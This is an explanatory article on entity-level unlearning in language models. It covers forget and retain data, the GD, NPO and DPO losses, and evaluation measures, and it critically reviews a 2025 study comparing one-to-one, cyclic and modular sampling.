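# Standard and Modular Sampling in Language Model Unlearning

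## Forget data, retain data and how unlearning is scored

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a machine-learning model that has already learned from it. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, this is usually done by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small set of examples. These examples are divided into a forget set, which contains the knowledge the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. A sampling scheme determines which examples from the two sets are used in training, how often, and in what pairs. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) argue that researchers have mostly accepted the usual schemes without testing them, and propose another that pairs the data on each person only with retain data related to that person.

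People want unlearning because of what language models memorize. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) mentions private details such as social security numbers, copyrighted text such as the Harry Potter novels, and biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. There is also legal pressure to remove private data, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act both give people a right to have their data deleted. That right is hard to reconcile with a model that can still recite the data.

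### The retrained model as the ideal

The surest way to make a model forget something is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact unlearning and distinguishes it from faster, approximate methods. Retraining also sets the standard for success, which is that an unlearned model should behave as if it had never been trained on the forget data.

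Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model from scratch each time a deletion request arrives. Someone would also have to find every passage about the target in a vast training corpus, as *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Outside auditors usually cannot see that corpus, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes. Without the retrained model, nobody can predict whether it would admit ignorance or make something up when asked about the deleted person.

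Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by using fictitious people. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in all, and fine-tuned language models on them. The task is to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors appear nowhere else, a copy of the base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors can serve as the retrained model, which takes a small fraction of the usual compute. None of the four methods they tried gave effective unlearning by this standard. The benchmark caught on, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the field's de facto testbed.

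### The objective and three losses

Suppose a model has learned that the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence. After unlearning it should no longer connect Varchi with Florence, but it should still know that Florence is a city in Italy. Bushipaka and colleagues, from whom the example comes, write the common objective of fine-tuning methods as

$$\min_{\theta}\; -L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

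Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the ordinary training loss on the forget set and on the retain set. For a question $x$ with a correct answer $y$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), let $q_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token number $t$ of the answer once it has the question and the earlier tokens. The loss is then

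$$L = -\left(\log q_1 + \log q_2 + \dots + \log q_T\right)$$

so it is small when the model gives each successive token of the correct answer a high probability. Normal training pushes the loss down. The minus sign before $L_f$ reverses this for the forget set: the optimizer makes "Florence" a less and less likely answer to "Where was Benedetto Varchi born?" The second term keeps the loss low on questions such as "In which country is Florence?", and λ sets how much weight the retain examples get.

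**Gradient difference (GD)** is this objective taken literally, with λ at 1:

$$L_{\text{GD}} = -L(D_f;\theta) + L(D_r;\theta)$$

$D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. The weakness is in the first term. An answer's loss grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, so the negative of that loss has no lower bound. Cutting the probability of "Florence" from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand lowers the total by about 4.6. Another hundredfold cut lowers it by the same amount, although the model had already stopped giving the answer. The retain loss can't fall below zero, so reducing it can lower the total by only a finite amount, while further forgetting can lower the total indefinitely.

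Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they ran gradient ascent, which is GD without the retain term, on TOFU, the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Adding a retain term did not prevent the collapse. On the smallest TOFU task, both versions came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. Users can stop training early, but the right moment varied from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern.

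Another problem is that making one answer less likely does not control where its probability goes. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that reversing the training loss makes the correct token less likely but does not guarantee higher entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. For example, a model that no longer answers "Florence" may answer "Siena" with full confidence.

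**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose for collapse. It replaces the forget term with

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{D_f}$ is the average over the forget set, $p_\theta$ is the probability of the whole answer under the current model, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before unlearning began, and β is a positive constant. However improbable the answer becomes, this loss cannot go below zero. The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

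$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $W$ is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. $W$ falls as the answer becomes less likely. Bushipaka and colleagues set β to 0.1. With that value, if the probability of every token in a twenty-token answer falls to a third of its original value, the whole answer becomes about 3.5 billion times less likely and $W$ falls to 0.2. The weight therefore reduces the updates gradually. A smaller β makes this reduction weaker, and in the limit of β = 0 NPO becomes gradient ascent.

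NPO slows the model's drift from its starting point but doesn't stop it. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance the parameters move grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In practice NPO still needs a retain term. Surprisingly, giving that term more weight can improve forgetting as well as retention. When they raised the weight, λ, from 0 to 2 on the task of forgetting a tenth of TOFU, the model also came closer to the retrained one on the forget set, and forgetting got worse only above 2. They guess that the retain examples preserve the general form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact.

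**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** is older than both its use in unlearning and NPO. Developers use it to train models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. For unlearning, the preferred answer $y_w$ is a refusal such as "I don't know", and the rejected answer $y_l$ is the true one, "Florence":

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

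with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. (Zhang and colleagues put a factor 1/β in front, which only changes the weight of this term against the retain loss.) Remove the part with $y_w$ and what remains is NPO, up to a constant factor. Yuan and colleagues call DPO a targeted method, since it specifies what the model should answer instead, and GD and NPO untargeted.

DPO is bounded like NPO, but it depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can widen the gap by making the refusal more likely while changing the true answer's probability much less. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in a model trained to refuse questions about invented authors. The overlap between its replies and the original answers fell from 0.98 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the probability of the original answers, adjusted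 for length, fell only from 0.99 to 0.35. Refusals can also spread to other topics, and Zhang and colleagues report models that answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable and trained on the refusals with the ordinary loss instead, so the "preference optimization" in the original TOFU results is not DPO.

### Single facts, whole people and their neighbors

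Instance-level unlearning removes particular facts chosen in advance, such as Varchi's birthplace. Entity-level unlearning removes everything the model has learned about Varchi, including his birthplace, writings and teachers. An entity can also be something other than a person, such as a book series or an institution. Bushipaka and colleagues study entity-level unlearning, as does TOFU.

Unlearning everything about an entity is the harder task, partly because nobody has a full list of what a model knows about someone. Ma and colleagues therefore separate the target set, which is all the model's knowledge of the entity, from the forget set, which is the questions and answers used to represent that knowledge during training. The two sets can match for TOFU's invented authors but almost never do for real people. Choi and colleagues collected 15,651 forget examples from Wikipedia on 20 famous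 people, nearly 800 for each, while TOFU has 20 for each author.

In principle, the retain data includes everything in the training data except the forget set, so researchers pick a small sample. They concentrate on data closely related to the target because they assume unlearning will damage that data first. TOFU gives that assumption some support. When Maini and colleagues used GD to unlearn 5% of its invented authors, performance dropped sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general world facts.

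Retain examples close to the forget set form a neighbor set. Bushipaka and colleagues distinguish three types of neighbor and add general knowledge to them:

| Retain data | Link to Benedetto Varchi | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct neighbor | A fact or place connected with him | In which country is Florence? |
| Indirect neighbor | A person of the same profession | What did the historian Leonardo Bruni write? |
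| Syntactic neighbor | A question of the same form | When was Donald Trump born? (beside "When was Benedetto Varchi born?") |
| General knowledge | None in particular | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |

The types can overlap. A question about Bruni's year of birth is an indirect neighbor because of its subject and a syntactic neighbor because of its wording. Profession is a rough proxy for closeness. Bushipaka and colleagues use it because earlier work did, and they say the real indirect links are hard to trace without examining the model's internal activations and training data. Names also vary between papers. TOFU's retain set consists of other authors, so in these terms it is a set of indirect neighbors.

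Good retain data takes time to collect, and *CURaTE* (2026) gives this as a reason for not using any. For methods that do use it, the choice of neighbors affects what the model retains after unlearning, as *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) found when it swapped one neighbor set for another.

### From three measures to two scores

With real people there is no retrained model to compare against, so researchers compare a model's output with the correct answers instead. Bushipaka and colleagues use three measures, each between 0 and 1.

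ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's reply and the correct answer, with gaps allowed. TOFU uses the recall version, which divides the length of that sequence by the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence" and the model replies "Benedetto Varchi was born in Siena", five of six words match, so the score is 0.83 even though the birthplace is wrong. Recall also ignores anything that follows a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues show a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, then repeats the word "work" over and over, and still gets a ROUGE score of 1.

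Answer probability ignores what the model actually writes and asks how likely it finds the correct answer. Bushipaka and colleagues take the plain average of the token probabilities $q_t$ that also enter the training loss:

$$P = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_T}{T}$$

They cite TOFU for this, but TOFU's own formula is $(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T)^{1/T}$, a geometric mean, which can differ widely from the plain average. If each word of the Varchi sentence is one token, and unlearning lowers the probability of "Florence" to 0.01 while the other five words stay at 0.95, the plain average is 0.79 and the geometric mean is 0.44. The plain average stays high despite the loss of the only informative word because the five easy words make up most of it. *ReLearn* (2025) raises a similar complaint about averaged token probabilities, and criticizes ROUGE-L for being sensitive to output length.

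Cosine similarity is meant to compare the meaning of two sentences. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, with negative values set to 0. Bushipaka and colleagues follow the set-up of Yuan and colleagues, but they compare the model's reply with the correct answer, while Yuan and colleagues compare its replies before and after unlearning. A model that gives the same wrong answer about Florence before and after unlearning therefore scores 1 on Yuan and colleagues' version and may score much lower on Bushipaka and colleagues' version.

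Forget efficacy (FE) combines the three measures on the forget set, where low agreement is the aim. Writing $R$ for ROUGE-L, $P$ for answer probability and $C$ for cosine similarity, each averaged over the questions,

$$\text{FE} = 1-\frac{R+P+C}{3}$$

Test utility (MU-T) combines the same measures on a test set of knowledge that should survive, this time with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{MU-T} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{R}+\dfrac{1}{P}+\dfrac{1}{C}}$$

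Bushipaka and colleagues do not use the retain set to compare settings because, unlike the test set, it changes across experiments. Yuan and colleagues introduced FE with more components, including a language-inference model that checks whether the reply implies the correct answer, so FE values from the two papers are not comparable.

A hypothetical model that scores $R$ = 0.20, $P$ = 0.10 and $C$ = 0.45 on the forget set has a mean of 0.25 and an FE of 0.75. A model that refuses every question might score 0.02, 0.60 and 0.13 and get the same FE while the old answers are still quite probable, so a high FE need not mean that the knowledge has gone. Retraining would not give an FE of 1 either. Yuan and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned without the forgotten TOFU authors still reached a ROUGE of 0.41 on questions about them, because its plausible inventions shared many words with the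 true answers.

If the same invented model scores $R$ = 0.80, $P$ = 0.60 and $C$ = 0.90 on the test set, the reciprocals are 1.25, 1.67 and 1.11. They add up to 4.03, so MU-T is 3 divided by 4.03, or 0.74. The ordinary mean is nearly the same, at 0.77. The difference is much larger when one measure is very low. If $P$ drops to 0.05 and the others stay the same, the ordinary mean is still 0.58, but MU-T falls to 0.13.

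## How one-to-one, cyclic and modular sampling pair the data

The formulas for GD, NPO and DPO average over whole sets, but training uses small batches, so a sampling scheme has to determine which examples enter each batch together. The four schemes that Bushipaka and colleagues compare each pair one forget example with one retain example. Training updates the model's parameters after every eight pairs.

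Pairing a forget example with a retain example guarantees only that both influence the same update. The forget and retain losses are added, so if two forget examples in the same batch swapped partners, the update would stay the same.

A small example shows how the schemes differ. Entity A has two forget examples, a1 and a2, and six retain examples, A1 to A6. Entity B has three forget examples, b1 to b3, and three retain examples, B1 to B3. The retain set also includes one general-knowledge example, G. This gives five forget examples and ten retain examples, with each set listed in the order given here.

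### Equal numbers in each epoch

An epoch is normally one pass through the training data. With two sets of different sizes it is unclear what one pass should mean. In one-to-one sampling it means one pass through the forget set, accompanied by the same number of retain examples. There is a fixed version and a random one. The fixed version works as follows, where $m$ is the number of forget examples:

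1. Before training, take the first $m$ examples from the retain set.
2. Pair the first forget example with the first retain example, the second with the second, and so on.
3. Use the same $m$ pairs in every epoch.

In the toy case this gives five pairs: a1 with A1, a2 with A2, b1 with A3, b2 with A4 and b3 with A5. Half the retain data never appears, however long training lasts. The missing half includes everything about B, because B comes later in the list.

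Bushipaka and colleagues trace this version to datasets whose two sets have equal sizes from the start. Their example is a public competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Participants had to make two language models forget short stories, invented biographies with phone and social security numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. The organizers split their documents into 697 to forget and 690 to keep, and they say the equal ratio makes the task harder.

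A competition participant who trains on equal numbers of forget and retain examples can use practically all the retain data provided. But in the 2025 comparison, Bushipaka and colleagues had 98 forget examples and 1,801 retain examples, and their fixed version keeps only the first 98 retain examples. It therefore tests what happens when most of the available retain set goes unused.

The random version replaces the fixed subset with a new one each time:

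1. At the start of an epoch, draw $m$ retain examples at random.
2. Pair each forget example with one of them.
3. Draw again for the next epoch.

The toy case still gives five pairs per epoch and uses half the retain data, but a different half each time. The chance that a particular retain example has not yet appeared halves with every epoch, reaching one in sixteen after four epochs.

This version comes from TOFU. To save computation, Maini and colleagues required that the work of unlearning grow in proportion to the size of the forget set, so they drew one random retain example each time the model saw a forget example. They defined an epoch as one cycle through the forget set, with at most as many retain examples as forget examples.

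When the retain set is much larger than the forget set, random draws cover it slowly. TOFU's largest task has 400 forget examples and 3,600 retain examples, and training lasts five epochs. As Bushipaka and colleagues point out, the model can see at most 2,000 of the retain examples. It reaches that limit only if no example is drawn twice. If each epoch independently draws 400 different examples, the model is expected to see about 1,600 distinct ones. On the smallest task, with 40 forget examples and 3,960 retain examples, the limit is 200, or 5% of the retain set.

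The random version became common mainly because people reused TOFU's code. Bushipaka and colleagues name five later papers that adopted it this way, including that of Yuan and colleagues, and say there are many more. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a common code base with nine unlearning methods, and the repositories of TOFU and of MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books, now direct users to it. Its developers built it partly because the same method could differ between benchmarks. NPO, for instance, was formulated differently in TOFU's code and in MUSE's. Shared code removes such discrepancies, but it can also carry a pairing rule into papers whose authors never thought of it as a choice.

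### Cycling through the forget set

In cyclic sampling, an epoch is one pass through the retain set:

1. Go through the retain examples in order and make one pair for each.
2. Take the forget examples in order as well, and return to the first after reaching the last.
3. Stop when every retain example has a partner.

With $m$ forget examples and $n$ retain examples, retain example $j$ is paired with forget example $((j-1) \bmod m)+1$. Each forget example appears $n/m$ times per epoch, rounded up or down if the division leaves a remainder.

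The toy case now gives ten pairs, uses all the retain data and presents each forget example twice. Four of the nine retain examples linked to an entity are paired with a forget example about the wrong entity: A3, A4 and A5 with examples about B, and B1 with one about A. The number depends on the order of the list. If the retain examples were shuffled, an average of 4.8 of the nine would be mismatched.

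With more people to forget, most pairs are mismatched. Bushipaka and colleagues have 20 people to forget, with about five forget examples each. If the pairing is random, a retain example linked to one of these people is paired with a forget example about the same person only about one time in 20. Most updates to weaken the link between Varchi and Florence would include retain examples about someone else's city or colleagues, although some of Varchi's own neighbors might still enter the same batch by chance. The 2025 paper treats these unrelated pairs as the scheme's main drawback.

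Cyclic sampling also does not keep to the training budget that motivated random one-to-one sampling. Collecting more retain data to protect the model makes each epoch longer. On the data of Bushipaka and colleagues, an epoch has 1,801 pairs under cyclic sampling and 98 under either one-to-one version, so four epochs of cyclic sampling involve far more training than four epochs of one-to-one sampling.

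The history of cyclic sampling is less clear than that of random one-to-one sampling. Bushipaka and colleagues cite two earlier works for it, but neither uses quite the same procedure. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) proposes gradient ascent, which has no retain term and therefore no pairs to form. Later work took from it the advice to forget a large set in parts, one after another. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025), which describes the winning entry in the competition, cycles through the retain set, returning to the first example after the last. The version in the 2025 comparison repeats the forget set instead.

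### Cycling within each entity

Modular sampling, or Modular Entity-Level Unlearning (MELU), keeps the repetition of cyclic sampling but confines it to one entity at a time. Bushipaka and colleagues introduced it as an alternative to unrelated pairs:

1. Group the forget examples and the retain examples by entity, and set the general examples aside.
2. Within each entity, cycle through its forget examples until every one of its retain examples has a partner.
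3. Pair each general example with a forget example drawn at random from the whole forget set.

The following table shows which forget example each retain example is paired with during one epoch of the toy case. Random one-to-one sampling has no row because its pairs change from epoch to epoch.

| Retain example | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | B1 | B2 | B3 | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
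| One-to-one, fixed | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | b3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cyclic | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | b3 | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
| Modular | a1 | a2 | a1 | a2 | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | b3 | any |

Modular sampling also gives ten pairs and uses all the retain data, with no mismatches among the nine examples linked to an entity. But it repeats the forget examples unevenly. Before G gets its random partner, each of A's forget examples appears three times and each of B's only once, while under cyclic sampling all five appear twice.

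In general, suppose entity $k$ has $m_k$ forget examples and $n_k$ retain examples, and there are $g$ general examples and $m$ forget examples in all. The average number of forget presentations per epoch for that entity's examples is then

$$\frac{n_k}{m_k}+\frac{g}{m}$$

where the second part is an expected value, since it depends on the random draws. In the toy case this comes to 3.2 for A and 1.2 for B. Under cyclic sampling the average over the whole forget set is the same, at 2, but it does not depend on the entity.

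Replacing cyclic with modular sampling therefore pairs forget examples with related retain examples, but it also makes the number of times the model trains to forget a person depend on how much retain data there is about that person's surroundings. A's examples appear in three times as many entity-linked pairs as B's, whether or not A is harder to forget. Either change could explain a difference in results between the two schemes.

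Modular sampling can miss forget examples when an entity has fewer retain examples than forget examples. If B had only B1 and B2, step 2 would pair them with b1 and b2 and then stop, so the model would never train to forget b3 unless G happened to draw it. Modular sampling would need an extra rule for such data, for example to reuse B1 for the third pair.

### What "1:1" refers to

In the 2025 comparison, "1:1" means that an epoch has as many different retain examples as forget examples. The term does not describe the mix inside each batch, since all four schemes, including cyclic and modular sampling, pair each forget example with one retain example.

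In the winning competition entry, Premptis and colleagues place a fixed number of retain examples directly after every forget example. If that number is two and the toy data is not split, a1 is followed by A1 and A2, a2 by A3 and A4, b1 by A5 and A6, b2 by B1 and B2, and b3 by B3 and G. One epoch covers all ten retain examples, as under cyclic sampling, but uses each forget example once instead of twice.

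In the 2025 comparison, the schemes that performed better than one-to-one sampling had equally balanced batches but used far more of them. One-to-one sampling's poor result is therefore not evidence against balanced batches.

### Every retain example needs an entity

One-to-one and cyclic sampling need only two lists. Modular sampling also needs a record of which person each retain example belongs to, unless the example is general knowledge. Bushipaka and colleagues had this information because of how they built their data. They started from Wikipedia Person Unlearning (WPU), a dataset about little-known people, in which the direct neighbors come from links on each person's Wikipedia page. For indirect neighbors, they asked a language model, LLaMA 3.3 70B, for six people in the same field as each person to be forgotten, and used questions about five of them in training. Each neighbor belongs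 to the person whose page linked to it or for whom the model suggested it.

Even with that record, a neighbor can belong to more than one person. The 20 people to be forgotten include the historians Varchi, Wilhelm Wattenbach and Theopompus. If a shared profession makes Leonardo Bruni a neighbor of Varchi, he is also a neighbor of the other two. Two forgotten people may also both have been born in Florence, and a question about the city would then be a direct neighbor of both. If the question is assigned to only one of them, the other goes without it. Copying it for both adds a retain presentation and, with it, another forget presentation.

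Bushipaka and colleagues acknowledge that modular sampling assumes clear boundaries between forget and retain examples, which may not exist when entities share attributes or contexts. Some examples do not clearly belong to one set. For instance, the model should retain facts about Florence, but a full answer to "Which humanists were born in Florence?" would name Varchi.

Modular sampling is also limited because it still pairs general-knowledge examples at random. These make up 293 of the 1,801 retain examples in the 2025 data, about a sixth. The method would be even harder to apply to TOFU, because Maini and colleagues built no links between its fictitious authors. Someone could match retain authors to forgotten ones by shared genre or birthplace, but would have to choose the rule and decide what to do with authors who match several forgotten ones.

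Bushipaka and colleagues suggest defining the connections with knowledge graphs, which store entities and the relations between them. The result would still depend on which relations count. Some earlier datasets treat two entities as direct neighbors only if their Wikipedia pages link to each other. Varchi's page links to the page on Florence, his birthplace, but that page does not link back, so Florence would not be his neighbor under that rule. A looser rule would include Florence, but it would also connect the city to every other person in the forget set who was born there, and modular sampling would still need a way to choose between them.

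## The 2025 comparison of the three sampling schemes

Bushipaka and colleagues presented their comparison in Porto on September 15, 2025, at an unlearning workshop attached to a European machine-learning conference. They tried twelve combinations on the same data, pairing each of the four schemes with GD, DPO and NPO.

### The data and the model

WPU covers 100 people whose Wikipedia pages get few views, and comes in sets of 2, 20 and 100. Bushipaka and colleagues used the set of 20, which includes the German novelist Siegfried Lenz and the American poet Ted Kooser. They wanted people with a modest online presence because they expect real deletion requests to come from such people. They also think models are trained on too much text about celebrities for unlearning to be practical.

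Besides the 98 forget examples, the data consist of a retain set and a test set:

| | Direct neighbors | Indirect neighbors | General knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 364 | 1,144 | 293 | 1,801 |
| Test set | 273 | 265 | 200 | 738 |

Nearly two-thirds of the retain set concerns other people of the same profession. Bushipaka and colleagues left 265 questions on indirect neighbors out of the retain set and used them for testing. For the direct neighbors, they asked LLaMA 3.3 70B to write three new questions about each forget answer. If the model has to forget that Adrienne Monnier is linked to Paris, for example, the test set includes questions about Paris. Subtracting the other two groups from the 738 test questions leaves 273 on direct neighbors, slightly fewer than three per forget answer.

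The 200 general test questions are a random sample from the general-knowledge set, and the paper does not say whether they overlap with the 293 used for training. If they do, cyclic and modular sampling train on up to 27% of the test questions in every epoch, while one-to-one sampling trains on far fewer. That would raise the test scores of cyclic and modular sampling for a reason unrelated to how well they protect knowledge.

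The model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. Before unlearning, Bushipaka and colleagues fine-tuned it for ten epochs on the forget, retain and test questions together. MU-T therefore measures whether the model still gives answers that it learned during this fine-tuning. The model was also trained on the forget answers at this stage, though it may already have known something about these people from its original training.

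Both stages used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices, which sets their size, was 64 for fine-tuning and 8 for unlearning. Every unlearning run lasted four epochs and weighted the forget and retain losses equally.

### Forgetting and utility under each scheme

Before unlearning, the model had an FE of 0.30 and an MU-T of 0.73. Bushipaka and colleagues consider unlearning successful if FE comes close to 1 while MU-T stays within about five points of where it started, roughly between 0.68 and 0.78. Each cell below gives FE first and MU-T second:

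| Loss | One-to-one, fixed | One-to-one, random | Cyclic | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.73 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.70 |
| DPO | 0.32 / 0.73 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.37 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

One-to-one sampling produced very little forgetting. FE rose from 0.30 to at most 0.37, so average agreement with the correct answers fell from 0.70 to no lower than 0.63. MU-T stayed near its starting value, as expected for a model that has barely changed. Drawing new retain examples in each epoch made no consistent difference. The random version forgot slightly more than the fixed one under DPO and slightly less under GD and NPO.

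Bushipaka and colleagues call one-to-one sampling ineffective, but the table shows this only over four epochs. In a separate run of 100 epochs, the random version with DPO reached an FE of 0.79.

Cyclic and modular sampling both produced far more forgetting, with an FE of at least 0.63 under every loss. The choice between them depends on the loss.

Modular sampling has its clearest advantage under DPO. Its FE is 0.82, compared with 0.70 for cyclic sampling, which means that average agreement with the correct answers on the forget set is 0.18 rather than 0.30. Its MU-T is only 0.01 lower.

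Under GD, modular sampling forgets less than cyclic sampling (its FE is 0.08 lower) but preserves more utility (its MU-T is 0.05 higher). Only modular sampling meets the paper's five-point standard. Someone removing private data might still prefer cyclic sampling for its higher FE, although neither result is attractive in practice. GD left the model with little variety in its output, which Bushipaka and colleagues attribute to degenerate text. DPO's output also became less varied because of its stock refusals, while NPO's stayed diverse.

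The two schemes are almost level under NPO, where modular sampling leads by 0.02 on FE and 0.01 on MU-T.

Modular sampling is ahead by about 0.02 on both scores when averaged over the three losses, which is a weak reason to recommend it in general. Its consistency is a better reason, since its FE varies by 0.24 across losses, compared with 0.34 for cyclic sampling. Bushipaka and colleagues also describe modular sampling as more stable. They attribute this to more consistent updates when the paired examples are related, but they did not measure how much the updates varied.

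Under DPO and NPO, both schemes also ended with a higher MU-T than the model had before unlearning. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model anything about Paris, so the extra training on retain examples is the more likely cause. If so, MU-T reflects some new learning as well as what the model retained.

### A second measure of forgetting

The table doesn't report word overlap, answer probability and cosine similarity separately, so it can't show whether the gain under DPO came from less probable answers or only from more refusals. The perplexities in the paper are a partial check. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure about the next token of the correct answer as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

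On the forget set, perplexity was about 39 before unlearning. With DPO, it rose to about 26 million under cyclic sampling and about 580 trillion under modular sampling. This suggests that modular sampling made the true answers less probable rather than only adding refusals.

Under GD, however, modular sampling has a lower FE than cyclic sampling, even though its perplexity on the forget set is about 18,000 times higher. The probability of the correct answers was already tiny under both schemes, so the difference in FE probably comes from the words the models wrote.

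These perplexities are a rough guide at best. Before unlearning, the model had a perplexity of 37,105 on the test set, even though it had just trained on those questions for ten epochs. An MU-T of 0.73 is possible only if the average answer probability is at least 0.47, which would be strange for a model that predicted most tokens poorly. A minority of extremely improbable tokens probably accounts for most of the perplexity.

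### Results for individual people

Bushipaka and colleagues also calculated both scores for each of the 20 people. Under DPO, FE exceeded 0.9 for three people with modular sampling and for one with cyclic sampling. The poet Amy Clampitt's score improved by about 20%. Under GD, modular sampling gave an FE of about 0.9 for most people, and Bushipaka and colleagues report that it gave better utility across them than cyclic sampling did.

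The gap between one-to-one sampling and the other two schemes was widest for the people who were hardest to forget. For Ted Kooser and the novelist Ann Brashares, FE stayed below 0.10 with one-to-one sampling but exceeded 0.50 with cyclic and modular sampling.

Bushipaka and colleagues say that with DPO and NPO, modular sampling did better than cyclic sampling on both scores for all 20 people. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result for DPO, where cyclic sampling has the slightly higher MU-T. The general questions might explain the difference, since they count toward the overall score but aren't tied to any particular person.

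Each person has only about five forget questions, so a large change in one answer can move that person's FE by more than 0.1. The increase in the number of people above 0.9, from one to three, could therefore come from a handful of answers. Consistent gains across all 20 people would be stronger evidence, if they replicated.

### Limits of the design

The paper gives one result for each combination, with no repeated runs and no error bars. Two of the schemes use random pairs, and DPO draws each refusal at random from a list of phrases, so a second run would change the scores somewhat, by an unknown amount. The gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 under NPO could easily be noise. The gap of 0.12 under DPO is more likely to be real, but it is a single result from one model and one set of 20 people.

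The paper also doesn't give the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. This matters most for one-to-one sampling, because it makes far fewer updates than the other schemes in four epochs. With a higher learning rate, the model might have forgotten more under this scheme, though how much MU-T would have fallen is unknown. Bushipaka and colleagues used the same number of epochs for every scheme and do not report tuning the schemes separately.

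The 2025 comparison tested the models' general ability with a multiple-choice exam labeled MMLU, but it cites the article that introduced MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten answer options per question. The score before unlearning, 12.42%, also fits MMLU-Pro better, because guessing would give about 10% on MMLU-Pro but 25% on the original exam, which has four options.

Across all twelve combinations, the exam scores ranged only from 12.24% to 13.42%. If the exam was MMLU-Pro, the model was already close to guessing before unlearning began, so its score had little room to fall. Bushipaka and colleagues take the steady scores under cyclic and modular sampling as a sign that unlearning can be stable when done properly. But in another of their GD runs, which used a smaller retain set, MU-T dropped from 0.73 to 0.34 while the exam score rose to 13.60%. The exam score didn't reflect that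 damage, so steady scores don't establish that a sampling scheme is safe.

Two entries elsewhere in the results also raise doubts about the reporting. The table includes a result for gradient ascent, although Bushipaka and colleagues write that they did not implement it. For NPO without retain data, FE, MU-T and both perplexities are identical to the values before unlearning. Either that run left the model practically unchanged or someone copied the starting values into the wrong row. Neither entry directly affects the sampling comparison.

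The authors acknowledge several limits of their own:

- LLaMA 3.3 70B, a close relative of the model under test, suggested the indirect neighbors and wrote many of the questions, so the results may not carry over to other model families.
- They tested only a few losses, and always unlearned all 20 people together. They did not compare modular sampling with sequential unlearning, which handles the forget set in parts.
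- They did not explain why modular and cyclic sampling are more stable, or why GD and NPO respond differently from DPO when the retain set changes.
- They did not use other tests of general ability, such as HellaSwag.

They plan to study more model families and losses, and to try modular sampling within sequential unlearning.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of modular sampling yet, and the same team's next paper on choosing data for unlearning does not pursue it. In *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) start from a few examples of unwanted output and use the model's gradients to select a forget set and a retain set from a large mixed collection. They cite the 2025 comparison for its results on neighbor sets and point out that such approaches need data with enough structure to identify neighbors. Modular sampling has the same requirement.

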